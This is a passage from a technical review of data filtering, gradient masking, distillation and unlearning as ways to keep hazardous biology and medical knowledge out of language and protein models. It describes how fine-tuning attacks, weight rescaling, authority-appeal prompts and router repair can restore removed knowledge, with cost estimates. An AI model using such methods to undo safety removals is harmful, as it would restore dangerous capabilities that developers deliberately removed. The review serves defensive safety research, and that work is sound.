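In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages. The first looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Most documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each of the other documents is to be hazardous and discards those above a threshold. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

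The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more blocked terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase. The weak filter uses the classifier only in the final phase, when training concentrates on high-quality text. The figures below are percentages.

| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
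|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so for the multiple-choice column they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the next column, the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models were at about chance on this second test but nine or ten points above chance on the first. They may still have relied on test-taking shortcuts, or they may have learned some of the biology from text the filter allowed. The unfiltered model's knowledge was also limited, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50% on the full benchmark.

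O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on papers from the collection behind the WMDP questions. The attack used 305 million tokens, or about 160,000 passages, at least 2.5 times as many examples as the largest attacks on TAR. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models defended with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one attack, and the researchers put the filtered models' advantage at more than a factor of ten. They didn't test RMU, and they left out TAR because it was expensive and delicate to train.

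The most convincing result came from a gentler attack, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged, as we would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge for unrelated text to restore.

Co-author Stephen Casper overstated the study's result when he said, in the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". According to a later study of protein models, discussed below, the same experiment shows that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance. The later study estimates that one such attack would cost less than $100.

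O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and argue that the real obstacle may be getting good training data. They suggest that collecting it could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, based on the cost of making WMDP. This is a loose estimate, since the WMDP figure also covers the questions, and the attack they tested used existing scientific papers. But they did find that data quality matters, since fine-tuning on documents that the filter had removed worked less well than fine-tuning on the same amount of text from the scientific papers.

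Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions about biology abstracts, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the models were fine-tuned and then tested with the abstract in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right papers may therefore not need to fine-tune a model protected only by filtering, although answering a question about an abstract is much easier than using a whole literature to plan an experiment.

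### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A filter is only as good as its labels. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting more than half of what it flags is harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method that tolerates missed documents better. Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token separately. Training then depends on the label:

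- On text labelled as unwanted, the program computes the gradient as usual but updates only the reserved weights.
- On text labelled as harmless, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, it updates everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject does less damage than it would in ordinary training, because the reserved weights already specialise in that subject and absorb most of the knowledge in the text.

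To measure how much knowledge escapes removal, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

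The main experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with RMU and with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the data.

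| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The RMU model needed about a tenth of that amount to recover, while the masked and strictly filtered models needed two thirds, which means they were close to learning the subject from scratch. A method probably can't do much better than the strict filter by removing knowledge alone. It would also have to make the model slower to learn.

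A model trained with masking needs about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from being a slightly worse model. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good at general text, its later relearning matched that of the model trained with the weak filter. The models were also too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the evidence covers only how well they predict encyclopaedia articles, not what an attacker could do with them.

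### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering and masking have to be in place before training starts. For models that already exist, the experiment with Korean suggested unlearning first and then training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The unlearned model may still have the knowledge in its weights, but little of it appears in its outputs, so the new network has little to copy.

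Lee and colleagues used distillation to train new networks to imitate models that had been unlearned with one of three methods, including RMU. The new networks relearned the material much more slowly than the models they imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never seen it. The result depended on how well the initial unlearning worked. On arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a method that trains the model towards uniform predictions. Distillation also worked less well after RMU.

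Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. If θ<sub>u</sub> is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the damaged weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N.$$

With α = 0, the model is unchanged, and with α = 1, nothing of it is left, so the method amounts to training from scratch. In between, a higher α makes the model more resistant to relearning the removed knowledge, but repairing the model takes more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering needs a label for every document.

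UNDO resembles Weight Distortion, which Siddiqui and colleagues tested on image classifiers. UNDO does not need a large labelled retain set, because the unlearned model's outputs can serve as labels for any unlabelled text.

The results were less impressive on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and repaired the model with 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train it. UNDO made the WMDP unlearning more resistant across seven attacks, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that more distillation would help. Even if it does, 60% of the compute needed for retraining is a lot to use for unlearning. The method makes most sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, since unlearning the large model first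 takes little extra compute.

### Filtering in protein models

Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open-weight models of biology. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) improved some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes, but they could not measure how much of the loss they had recovered because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can restore excluded knowledge quickly in some cases, and that linear probes can find some of it in the activations without fine-tuning.

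Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, made the missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2 on filtered and unfiltered data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. ESM-2 learns to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model learns to predict words. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data.

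Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. The largest models also became worse at ranking mutations of viral proteins by their effects. At 3 billion parameters, the average correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and stayed about the same for other proteins. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family the unfiltered model had learned best.

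Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a common data-centre chip, and cost $47 to $79. Recovery took more computation as the models grew, with the largest needing three to six times as much as the model with 650 million parameters. Even so, 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining, were enough at every size.

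Filtered models can also recover some of the lost performance without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so a gap of 0.091 remained. The filtered model had probably learned more about ranking mutations in general, which also helped with viral proteins.

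The study didn't test an unlearning method, so it can't show whether filtering is better or worse than removing the knowledge later. Its estimate of what it takes to restore the knowledge also leaves out the work of finding the data. Protein sequences are easy to find because they are in public databases, but practical knowledge that nobody has published could be much harder to obtain. The researchers trained only one model per setting, and they measured how well the models predict proteins, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm.

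### Models that behave the same can learn at different speeds

All these comparisons treat slow recovery as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that recovery speed is much less closely tied to what a model contains. A model can contain no information about the target, as measured by the mutual information Deeb and Roger used to define removal, and still learn it in a single step.

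A version of one of their examples needs only two weights. Suppose a model's output is f = ab, and an attacker wants it to be 1. Take one model with a = 1 and another with a = 8, both with b = 0. Both output zero, and neither reveals anything about the target. The attacker now trains b with the squared loss (ab − 1)²/2. Its gradient with respect to b is a(ab − 1), which equals −a when b is zero. One step with learning rate η therefore gives

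$$b = \eta a, \qquad f = ab = \eta a^2.$$

The second model's output moves 64 times as far as the first's. With a learning rate of 0.01, the outputs after one step are 0.01 and 0.64, and the first model needs 102 steps to reach 0.64. If a were also zero, the gradient would be zero and the model would never learn by this method.

The slow model still isn't secure, because an attacker can make it recover as fast as the other model by raising the learning rate 64-fold, or by changing a from 1 to 8, which leaves the output at zero. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of slow recovery has to hold for the fastest-recovering version of a model that an attacker can easily reach.

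Language models have the same kind of freedom. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. Multiplying the query weights by α and dividing the key weights by α leaves this product, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. But under plain gradient descent, this rescaling is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate for the key weights by α² and dividing the one for the query weights by α². The rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no data or training.

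Rescaling greatly sped up recovery in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that the researchers had trained to classify news and then made to unlearn two of the four topics. The unlearned model recovered in 280 steps without rescaling and in 25 with α = 32. They used the best of three learning rates in each case, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they ran only one seed.

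The same experiment includes an exception to the pattern in this section, in which knowledge removed later was harder to restore than knowledge the model had never been taught. A copy of BERT-Tiny that had never trained on the news task learned the two topics in about 75 steps, while the unlearned models took 252 on average. The comparison isn't clean, because the untrained copy was also bad at the other two topics (34% accuracy against 96%), and its original pretraining may have covered business and world news. But it shows that a model never trained on a task can learn it quickly when its general knowledge already supports the task.

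### The challenge to Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then applied the rescaling to the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned the models on 1,172 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, in 293 updates, and kept 100 others for testing. The table shows averages over three runs with different seeds, which changed only the order of the questions. The last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

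| Model | α | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. When rescaled with α = 8, it caught up on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had lost none of its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Later in the paper, they limit this conclusion to these runs and this attack budget.

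The experiment shows that a modest difference in learning speed can depend on how the weights are scaled, so an evaluator can't attribute such a difference to filtering without checking the scaling. The experiment doesn't show that the advantage of filtering disappears.

The biggest problem is that the researchers never ran the unfiltered model with α = 8, which might have made it learn faster too. An attacker would choose the best scaling for each model. Slowing the unfiltered model with α = 1/24 doesn't replace this test, because an attacker could reverse the change.

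The result on the training questions also differs from that on the held-out questions, where the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three seeds, both the gap and its apparent narrowing could be noise. Shortcuts also make the scores harder to interpret. Three other models could correctly guess 405 of the 1,273 questions from the options alone. A model that learned to get all of these right and guessed the rest at random would score about 49%, so much of the filtered model's 54% may have nothing to do with biology.

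The attack by Rosati and colleagues was also very different from the one it is meant to reinterpret. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues trained on test questions for 293 steps. Rosati and colleagues also used plain gradient descent with a single learning rate, whereas developers normally train language models with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. They acknowledge that rescaling may act differently under other optimisers. *DETER* notes that fine-tuning works less well when the attacker's optimiser differs from the one used in pretraining. It also picks the fastest learning rate for each model and seed, which is the least a fair comparison of speeds requires.

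O'Brien and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but Lee and colleagues compared models at several learning rates and found that those with hidden knowledge relearned faster at every one. This answers the simplest form of the objection, that one model just takes smaller steps, but not the form in which different parts of the network are out of proportion. To settle the question for *Deep Ignorance*, someone would need to attack both models with the original papers, tune the scaling, optimiser and learning rate separately for each, and test them on questions without shortcuts.

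The objection also applies only to learning speed. Rescaling can make a model learn faster, but it can't supply a fact that was in neither the model's weights nor its training data. Retraining on T, the test with independent facts, can therefore still show that knowledge was hidden. But it can't show how long an attacker would need to teach a model something it doesn't know, which is what matters for the filtered models.

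## Do recovery results change as models grow?

Most models in these recovery experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more. If unlearned knowledge were easier to restore in larger models, tests on small ones would make unlearning look safer than it is. To find out whether size has this effect, researchers have to repeat the same training and attack on models of several sizes.

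Three studies from 2026 examined this question for methods that work during pretraining. The researchers trained their own models on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Their results for data filtering seem to conflict. Two studies present it as more robust in larger models, while the third found that it took slightly less fine-tuning to undo in larger models than in smaller ones.

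### Removing single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to keep the models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. Ordinary filters discard whole documents, but Rathi and Radford also filtered individual medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces these tokens with a blank symbol.

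They first compared the models before any attack. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth as much computation if the filtering removed documents, and less than a 7,000th as much if it removed tokens. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

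Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models did. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation rises with the square of model size, so a thirtieth of the computation is enough to train a model about 5.5 times smaller. The largest document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The figure of 7,000 is less certain. The largest model that Rathi and Radford trained used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so the estimate probably extends a fitted line well beyond their models.

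They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, using whichever learning rate got there fastest. As the models grew, undoing each method took a smaller share of pretraining computation, and that share fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many.

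So filtering's advantage over RMU grew, but filtering itself did not become harder to undo by this measure. Ordinary document filtering also had only a modest advantage. In the selective gradient masking experiment, undoing a weak document filter took 6.5 times as many steps as undoing RMU.

### The same attack at seven sizes

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, with seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), resembles selective gradient masking. It adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Text on cybersecurity, for instance, activates and always trains the cybersecurity module, but only sometimes trains the shared weights. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject.

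Training one GRAM model can replace training several filtered models, because the developer can delete a different set of modules for each group of users. When half the training data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model also kept much less of the unwanted knowledge than a filtered model did.

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge with a compute ratio. Let L(s) be the loss of an ordinary, unfiltered model on some subject after s training steps, and let ℓ be a model's final loss on that subject. Then

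$$\text{Compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{unfiltered}})}.$$

A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts the subject as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through its training. In a small test on children's stories, fine-tuning raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.78 to 0.87 in filtered models and from 0.84 to 0.98 in models that had unlearned the topics after training.

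To compare model sizes, the researchers kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. Small filtered models regained a lot of ability in the removed subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell both before and after the attack, and the gap between the two values narrowed. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size.

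Roland and colleagues suggest a reason why the ratio fell even before the attack. Much of what a small model learns from any text is how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. Larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, so they lose more from filtering.

The attack budget explains part of the rest. The four special subjects, including virology, were about 1% of the training data in total at every model size. If each subject had an equal share, the smallest unfiltered model saw about 2.5 million tokens on each, and the largest about 250 million. On that assumption, the attacker had a fifth as much text on a subject as the smallest unfiltered model had learned from, but only a five-hundredth as much as the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the attack shrinks relative to the training data and that a bigger attack should recover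 more.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

*DETER* adds a second step to filtering. A classifier ranks documents by how medical they are, and the filter discards the top fifth of the text. This removes 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it discards are not medical. The most medical quarter of the discarded text becomes the forget set.

After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step of gradient ascent on the forget set. In outline, this suppression step is

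$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta),$$

where η<sub>t</sub> is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. Gradient ascent easily ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between keep repairing the damage. Suppression adds about 2% to the computation.

The optimiser normally keeps running averages of past gradients, and the method keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. When the researchers shared the averages in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on PubMed rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, which made suppression look far more effective. But the model was no harder to fine-tune, and it had also become very bad at biology.

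The researchers measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on PubMed papers until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took, averaged over three orderings of the data. The RMU models had first been trained on data that passed the document filter.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
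|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

As models grew, recovery after suppression went from taking three times as much effort as recovery after filtering alone to taking twenty times as much. This ratio also rose when suppression began only 60% of the way through pretraining, with values of 3.7, 6.8 and 16.0 at the three smaller model sizes.

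However, the larger models also trained for longer, so they went through more suppression steps. The batch size in *DETER* implies about 140 steps for the smallest model and 1,260 for the largest. For the largest model, *DETER* also lowered c from 5 to 3 and raised the share of tokens hidden by token filtering from 15% to 20%, so the last row isn't an exact continuation of the others.

Suppression's advantage also depends on the test. The researchers continued the attack on the two largest models and tested them on medical questions. By the end, the suppressed models still scored worse than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. Token filtering caught up with suppression sooner at the larger size.

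### Three ways to count the cost

*DETER* counts tokens, while Rathi and Radford count a share of pretraining. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model in *DETER* trained on about 2.26 billion tokens and the largest on 20.6 billion. Undoing suppression therefore took

$$\frac{0.39\text{ million}}{2{,}260\text{ million}} \approx 0.017\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2.09\text{ million}}{20{,}600\text{ million}} \approx 0.010\%$$

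of the pretraining tokens. A token takes about the same computation in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so these are also shares of computation. The number of tokens rose fivefold, but the share fell by about 40%.

A third option is to count computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a larger model on the same number of tokens takes more computation.

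| Cost of undoing the defence | 113M model | 1,030M model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, tokens | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | down 23% |
| Filtering, share of pretraining | 0.0058% | 0.0005% | down 92% |
| Filtering, operations | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | up 7 times |
| Suppression, tokens | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | up 5 times |
| Suppression, share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | down 41% |
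| Suppression, operations | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | up 49 times |

The number of tokens matters most when an attacker struggles to find good text, and the number of operations matters most when the attacker has to pay for chips. The share of pretraining shows how much less compute the attack takes than training a new model, but it is little help in judging whether someone can afford the attack. The share also depends on how long the developer trained the model. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on about 80 tokens per parameter, so the same attack would be about a quarter of the share it would be for a model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

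In the experiment with protein models, undoing the filter took more computation at larger sizes, which fits this pattern. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the filter worked better, because any training takes more computation on a larger model.

### Do the filtering results conflict?

The three studies differ in more than their units.

| | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues | *DETER* |
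|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | six, 61M to 1.8B | seven, 50M to 5B | four, 113M to 1,030M |
| Removed subject | medicine | cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | medicine |
| End of the attack | when the model matches an unfiltered one | after about 0.5 million tokens | when the model matches an unfiltered one |
| Measure | share of pretraining computation | compute ratio after the attack | tokens |
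| Trend for filtering as models grow | cheaper to undo, but its lead over RMU grows | regains less | takes slightly fewer tokens to undo |

The results of Rathi and Radford and of *DETER* agree when expressed in the same units. In both, larger models needed less training, relative to pretraining, to undo filtering. RMU did worse than filtering in Rathi and Radford and slightly better in *DETER*, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because *DETER* applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data. Its comparison therefore shows only what RMU adds to filtering.

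The fall from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens is also too small to count as a trend, because it is less than the 40,960 tokens used in a single attack step. The choice of optimiser mattered more. The main experiments used Muon for most of the weights. With AdamW instead, undoing the filter took 0.27 million tokens at the smallest size and 0.19 million at the next.

The results of *DETER* and the GRAM study are harder to reconcile. A filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 0.10 million tokens of PubMed, while 0.5 million tokens on a removed subject restored little in a 5-billion-parameter model. Both figures are token counts, so different units can't explain the discrepancy.

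This is probably because the two targets require different things. *DETER* trained both the filtered and the unfiltered model on educational web pages. Neither model had been trained much on the style of PubMed papers, so a few steps of fine-tuning could lower the loss by teaching that style. The filtered models also started close to the target. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.23 above that of the unfiltered model, compared with 11.10 above it after suppression.

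Scores on medical questions support this explanation. Before the attack, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time it matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers from PubMed, the gap was 1.54, so it had not become any better at answering medical questions. The model therefore probably learned what a medical paper looks like from the 0.10 million tokens, rather than learning medicine.

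Roland and colleagues guarded against this problem by including general research papers, in the same format as the papers on the removed subjects, in every model's training data. Their unfiltered model had also learned from the same kind of text as the test. To match it, a filtered model needed knowledge of the subject, and half a million tokens could supply only part of that knowledge.

None of the three studies measures how much fine-tuning it takes to reach a fixed level of knowledge. They compare each model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and larger unfiltered models have more knowledge, so the target rises with size. An attacker may need only a certain amount of knowledge, even if the unfiltered model has much more. The comparison with a 330-million-parameter model suggests that a large filtered model could already be close to that level before any fine-tuning.

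### Unlearning after pretraining

Less evidence exists about unlearning in finished models of different sizes, and most of it concerns the models' outputs without any fine-tuning attack. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on material about TOFU's fictional authors, then applied unlearning to a tenth of it.

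Larger models had memorised more before unlearning. The overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones grew roughly as N<sup>0.27</sup> for the original questions and N<sup>0.11</sup> for paraphrased ones, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would score about 1.9 times as high on the original wording and 1.3 times as high on paraphrases. The trend can't continue for long because the score can't exceed 1, and the 7-billion-parameter model was already close to 1 on the original questions.

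After unlearning, models of every size scored in a similar range on the forgotten material, and the larger models kept more of their other knowledge. The similar scores may come partly from the stopping rule in margin self-correction, one of the two methods. This method lowers the score of each forgotten token until it no longer stands out from the model's most likely alternatives, and stops when this is true of enough tokens, so its endpoint is meant to be much the same at every model size. The other method, an NPO variant called SimNPO, has no such rule and showed the same pattern, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

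Di Gennaro and colleagues did not fine-tune the unlearned models of different sizes to see what knowledge returned. They tested whether rounding weights to 4 bits restored knowledge, but only on models with 7 billion parameters. Their comparison of sizes also used newly taught facts, which some methods seem to remove more thoroughly than knowledge from pretraining. Unlearning may have hidden these facts just as well in the larger models as in the smaller ones, yet left them easier to restore in the larger models.

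Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied recovery by prompting. They trained four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters to unlearn either the Harry Potter books or facts about US senators from 2000 to 2010. One unlearning method, taken from *Who's Harry Potter*, fine-tuned the model on generic text. The other combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions.

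They then asked 300 questions on each subject, first plainly and then with an appeal to authority, for example by posing as a Hogwarts records official. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each version.

| Model | Potter, generic text | Potter, gradient ascent | Senators, generic text | Senators, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 7.0 → 13.7 | 4.3 → 20.7 | 6.0 → 5.7 | 4.7 → 9.7 |
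| LLaMA-2-7B | 11.7 → 12.7 | 9.0 → 25.3 | 6.0 → 8.3 | 6.0 → 19.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.3 → 37.0 | 16.0 → 33.0 | 38.0 → 43.0 | 20.0 → 34.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 23.7 → 18.3 | 16.0 → 31.7 | 30.3 → 48.7 | 19.7 → 36.3 |
| Correlation of size with relative recovery | −0.92 | −0.96 | +0.87 | −0.12 |

Relative recovery is the rise in score divided by the score on the plain questions. By this measure, larger models recovered less about Harry Potter than smaller ones did. They recovered more about senators after fine-tuning on generic text, but with gradient ascent, size made almost no difference for senators.

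The strongest of these correlations is mostly due to the choice of measure. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the appeal to authority added 15.7 to 17.0 percentage points at every model size. Relative recovery was lower in the larger models only because they had already answered more of the plain questions correctly. In total, the two largest models revealed more about the books than the two smallest.

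The change of sign could also be chance. With only four models, a correlation has to be above 0.95 or below -0.95 to pass the usual test of significance, and the +0.87 for senators does not. The models also differ in more than size, since the smallest comes from the older OPT family. Fine-tuning on generic text barely lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on senators, from 55.5% to 50.6% over all the prompt styles, so there was little lost knowledge for a prompt to recover.

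### Few sizes and harmless subjects

The pretraining studies provide firmer evidence than this, but each covers only four to seven model sizes. *DETER* pretrained each model once, so its three repeats of each attack don't show how much the result depends on the original training run. Roland and colleagues trained models up to 800 million parameters three times, but trained the 2 and 5 billion parameter models, which matter most for extending a trend, only once. Because every study increased the training data along with model size, none can separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

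It is also unclear whether results for medical knowledge apply to dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Even small models learn some medicine from web pages, and loss on medical text falls steadily as models grow. A skill such as carrying out a cyberattack may be absent from small models and appear only when a model can combine many steps. Small models would then have no such skill to remove or restore, and their results would be of little use for predicting what happens once it appears.

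Filters may also fail differently at large scale. A filter that misses 1% of the documents on a subject lets through ten times as many when the corpus is ten times as large. Larger models are also better at learning from a few examples. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. They warn that filtering could become more effective as models grow to some size, then less effective beyond it, as models learn the subject from the few documents the filter missed or from documents that a search tool retrieves.

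Recovery of hazardous knowledge could grow with model size even if recovery of invented facts does not. No model of any size can work out where an imaginary author was born, so a result on TOFU depends on what the model stored and how well unlearning hid it. Hazardous knowledge, however, is connected to ordinary science, so a larger model might fill a gap in its knowledge of a pathogen by reasoning from the biology that its developer wanted to keep.

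## How far do small-model results apply to frontier systems?

Most unlearning studies use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because a researcher can attack such a model hundreds of times on a few chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Antipov, 2026, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*), 350 times as many as Llama-3-8B. The pretraining studies that looked for trends with size stopped at 5 billion parameters, so applying those trends to K3.1 Pro would mean extrapolating by a factor of 560.

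Even a reliable trend across model sizes wouldn't establish how far small-model results apply to frontier systems, because developers also design, train and deploy frontier models differently. Some of these differences probably make removed knowledge easier to recover, while others increase the resources an attack requires.

### Mixtures of experts

Llama-3-8B uses all its weights for every token. K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the activations for a token, the layer's output is roughly

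$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where E<sub>i</sub> is an expert and g<sub>i</sub> is the weight that the router gives it. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, or 3.7% of the total. By that count it is only 13 times as large as Llama-3-8B.

Mixture-of-experts models add another way for unlearning to hide knowledge without removing it. Suppose the router normally sends text about viruses to experts 3 and 17. Training on the forget set could damage those two experts, or it could change the router to send such text elsewhere. In the second case, the experts would still contain all their knowledge, and an attacker would only have to repair the router, which is a tiny part of the network. A developer could also use this design to remove knowledge, by confining a subject to a few experts and deleting them, as selective gradient masking does with reserved weights.

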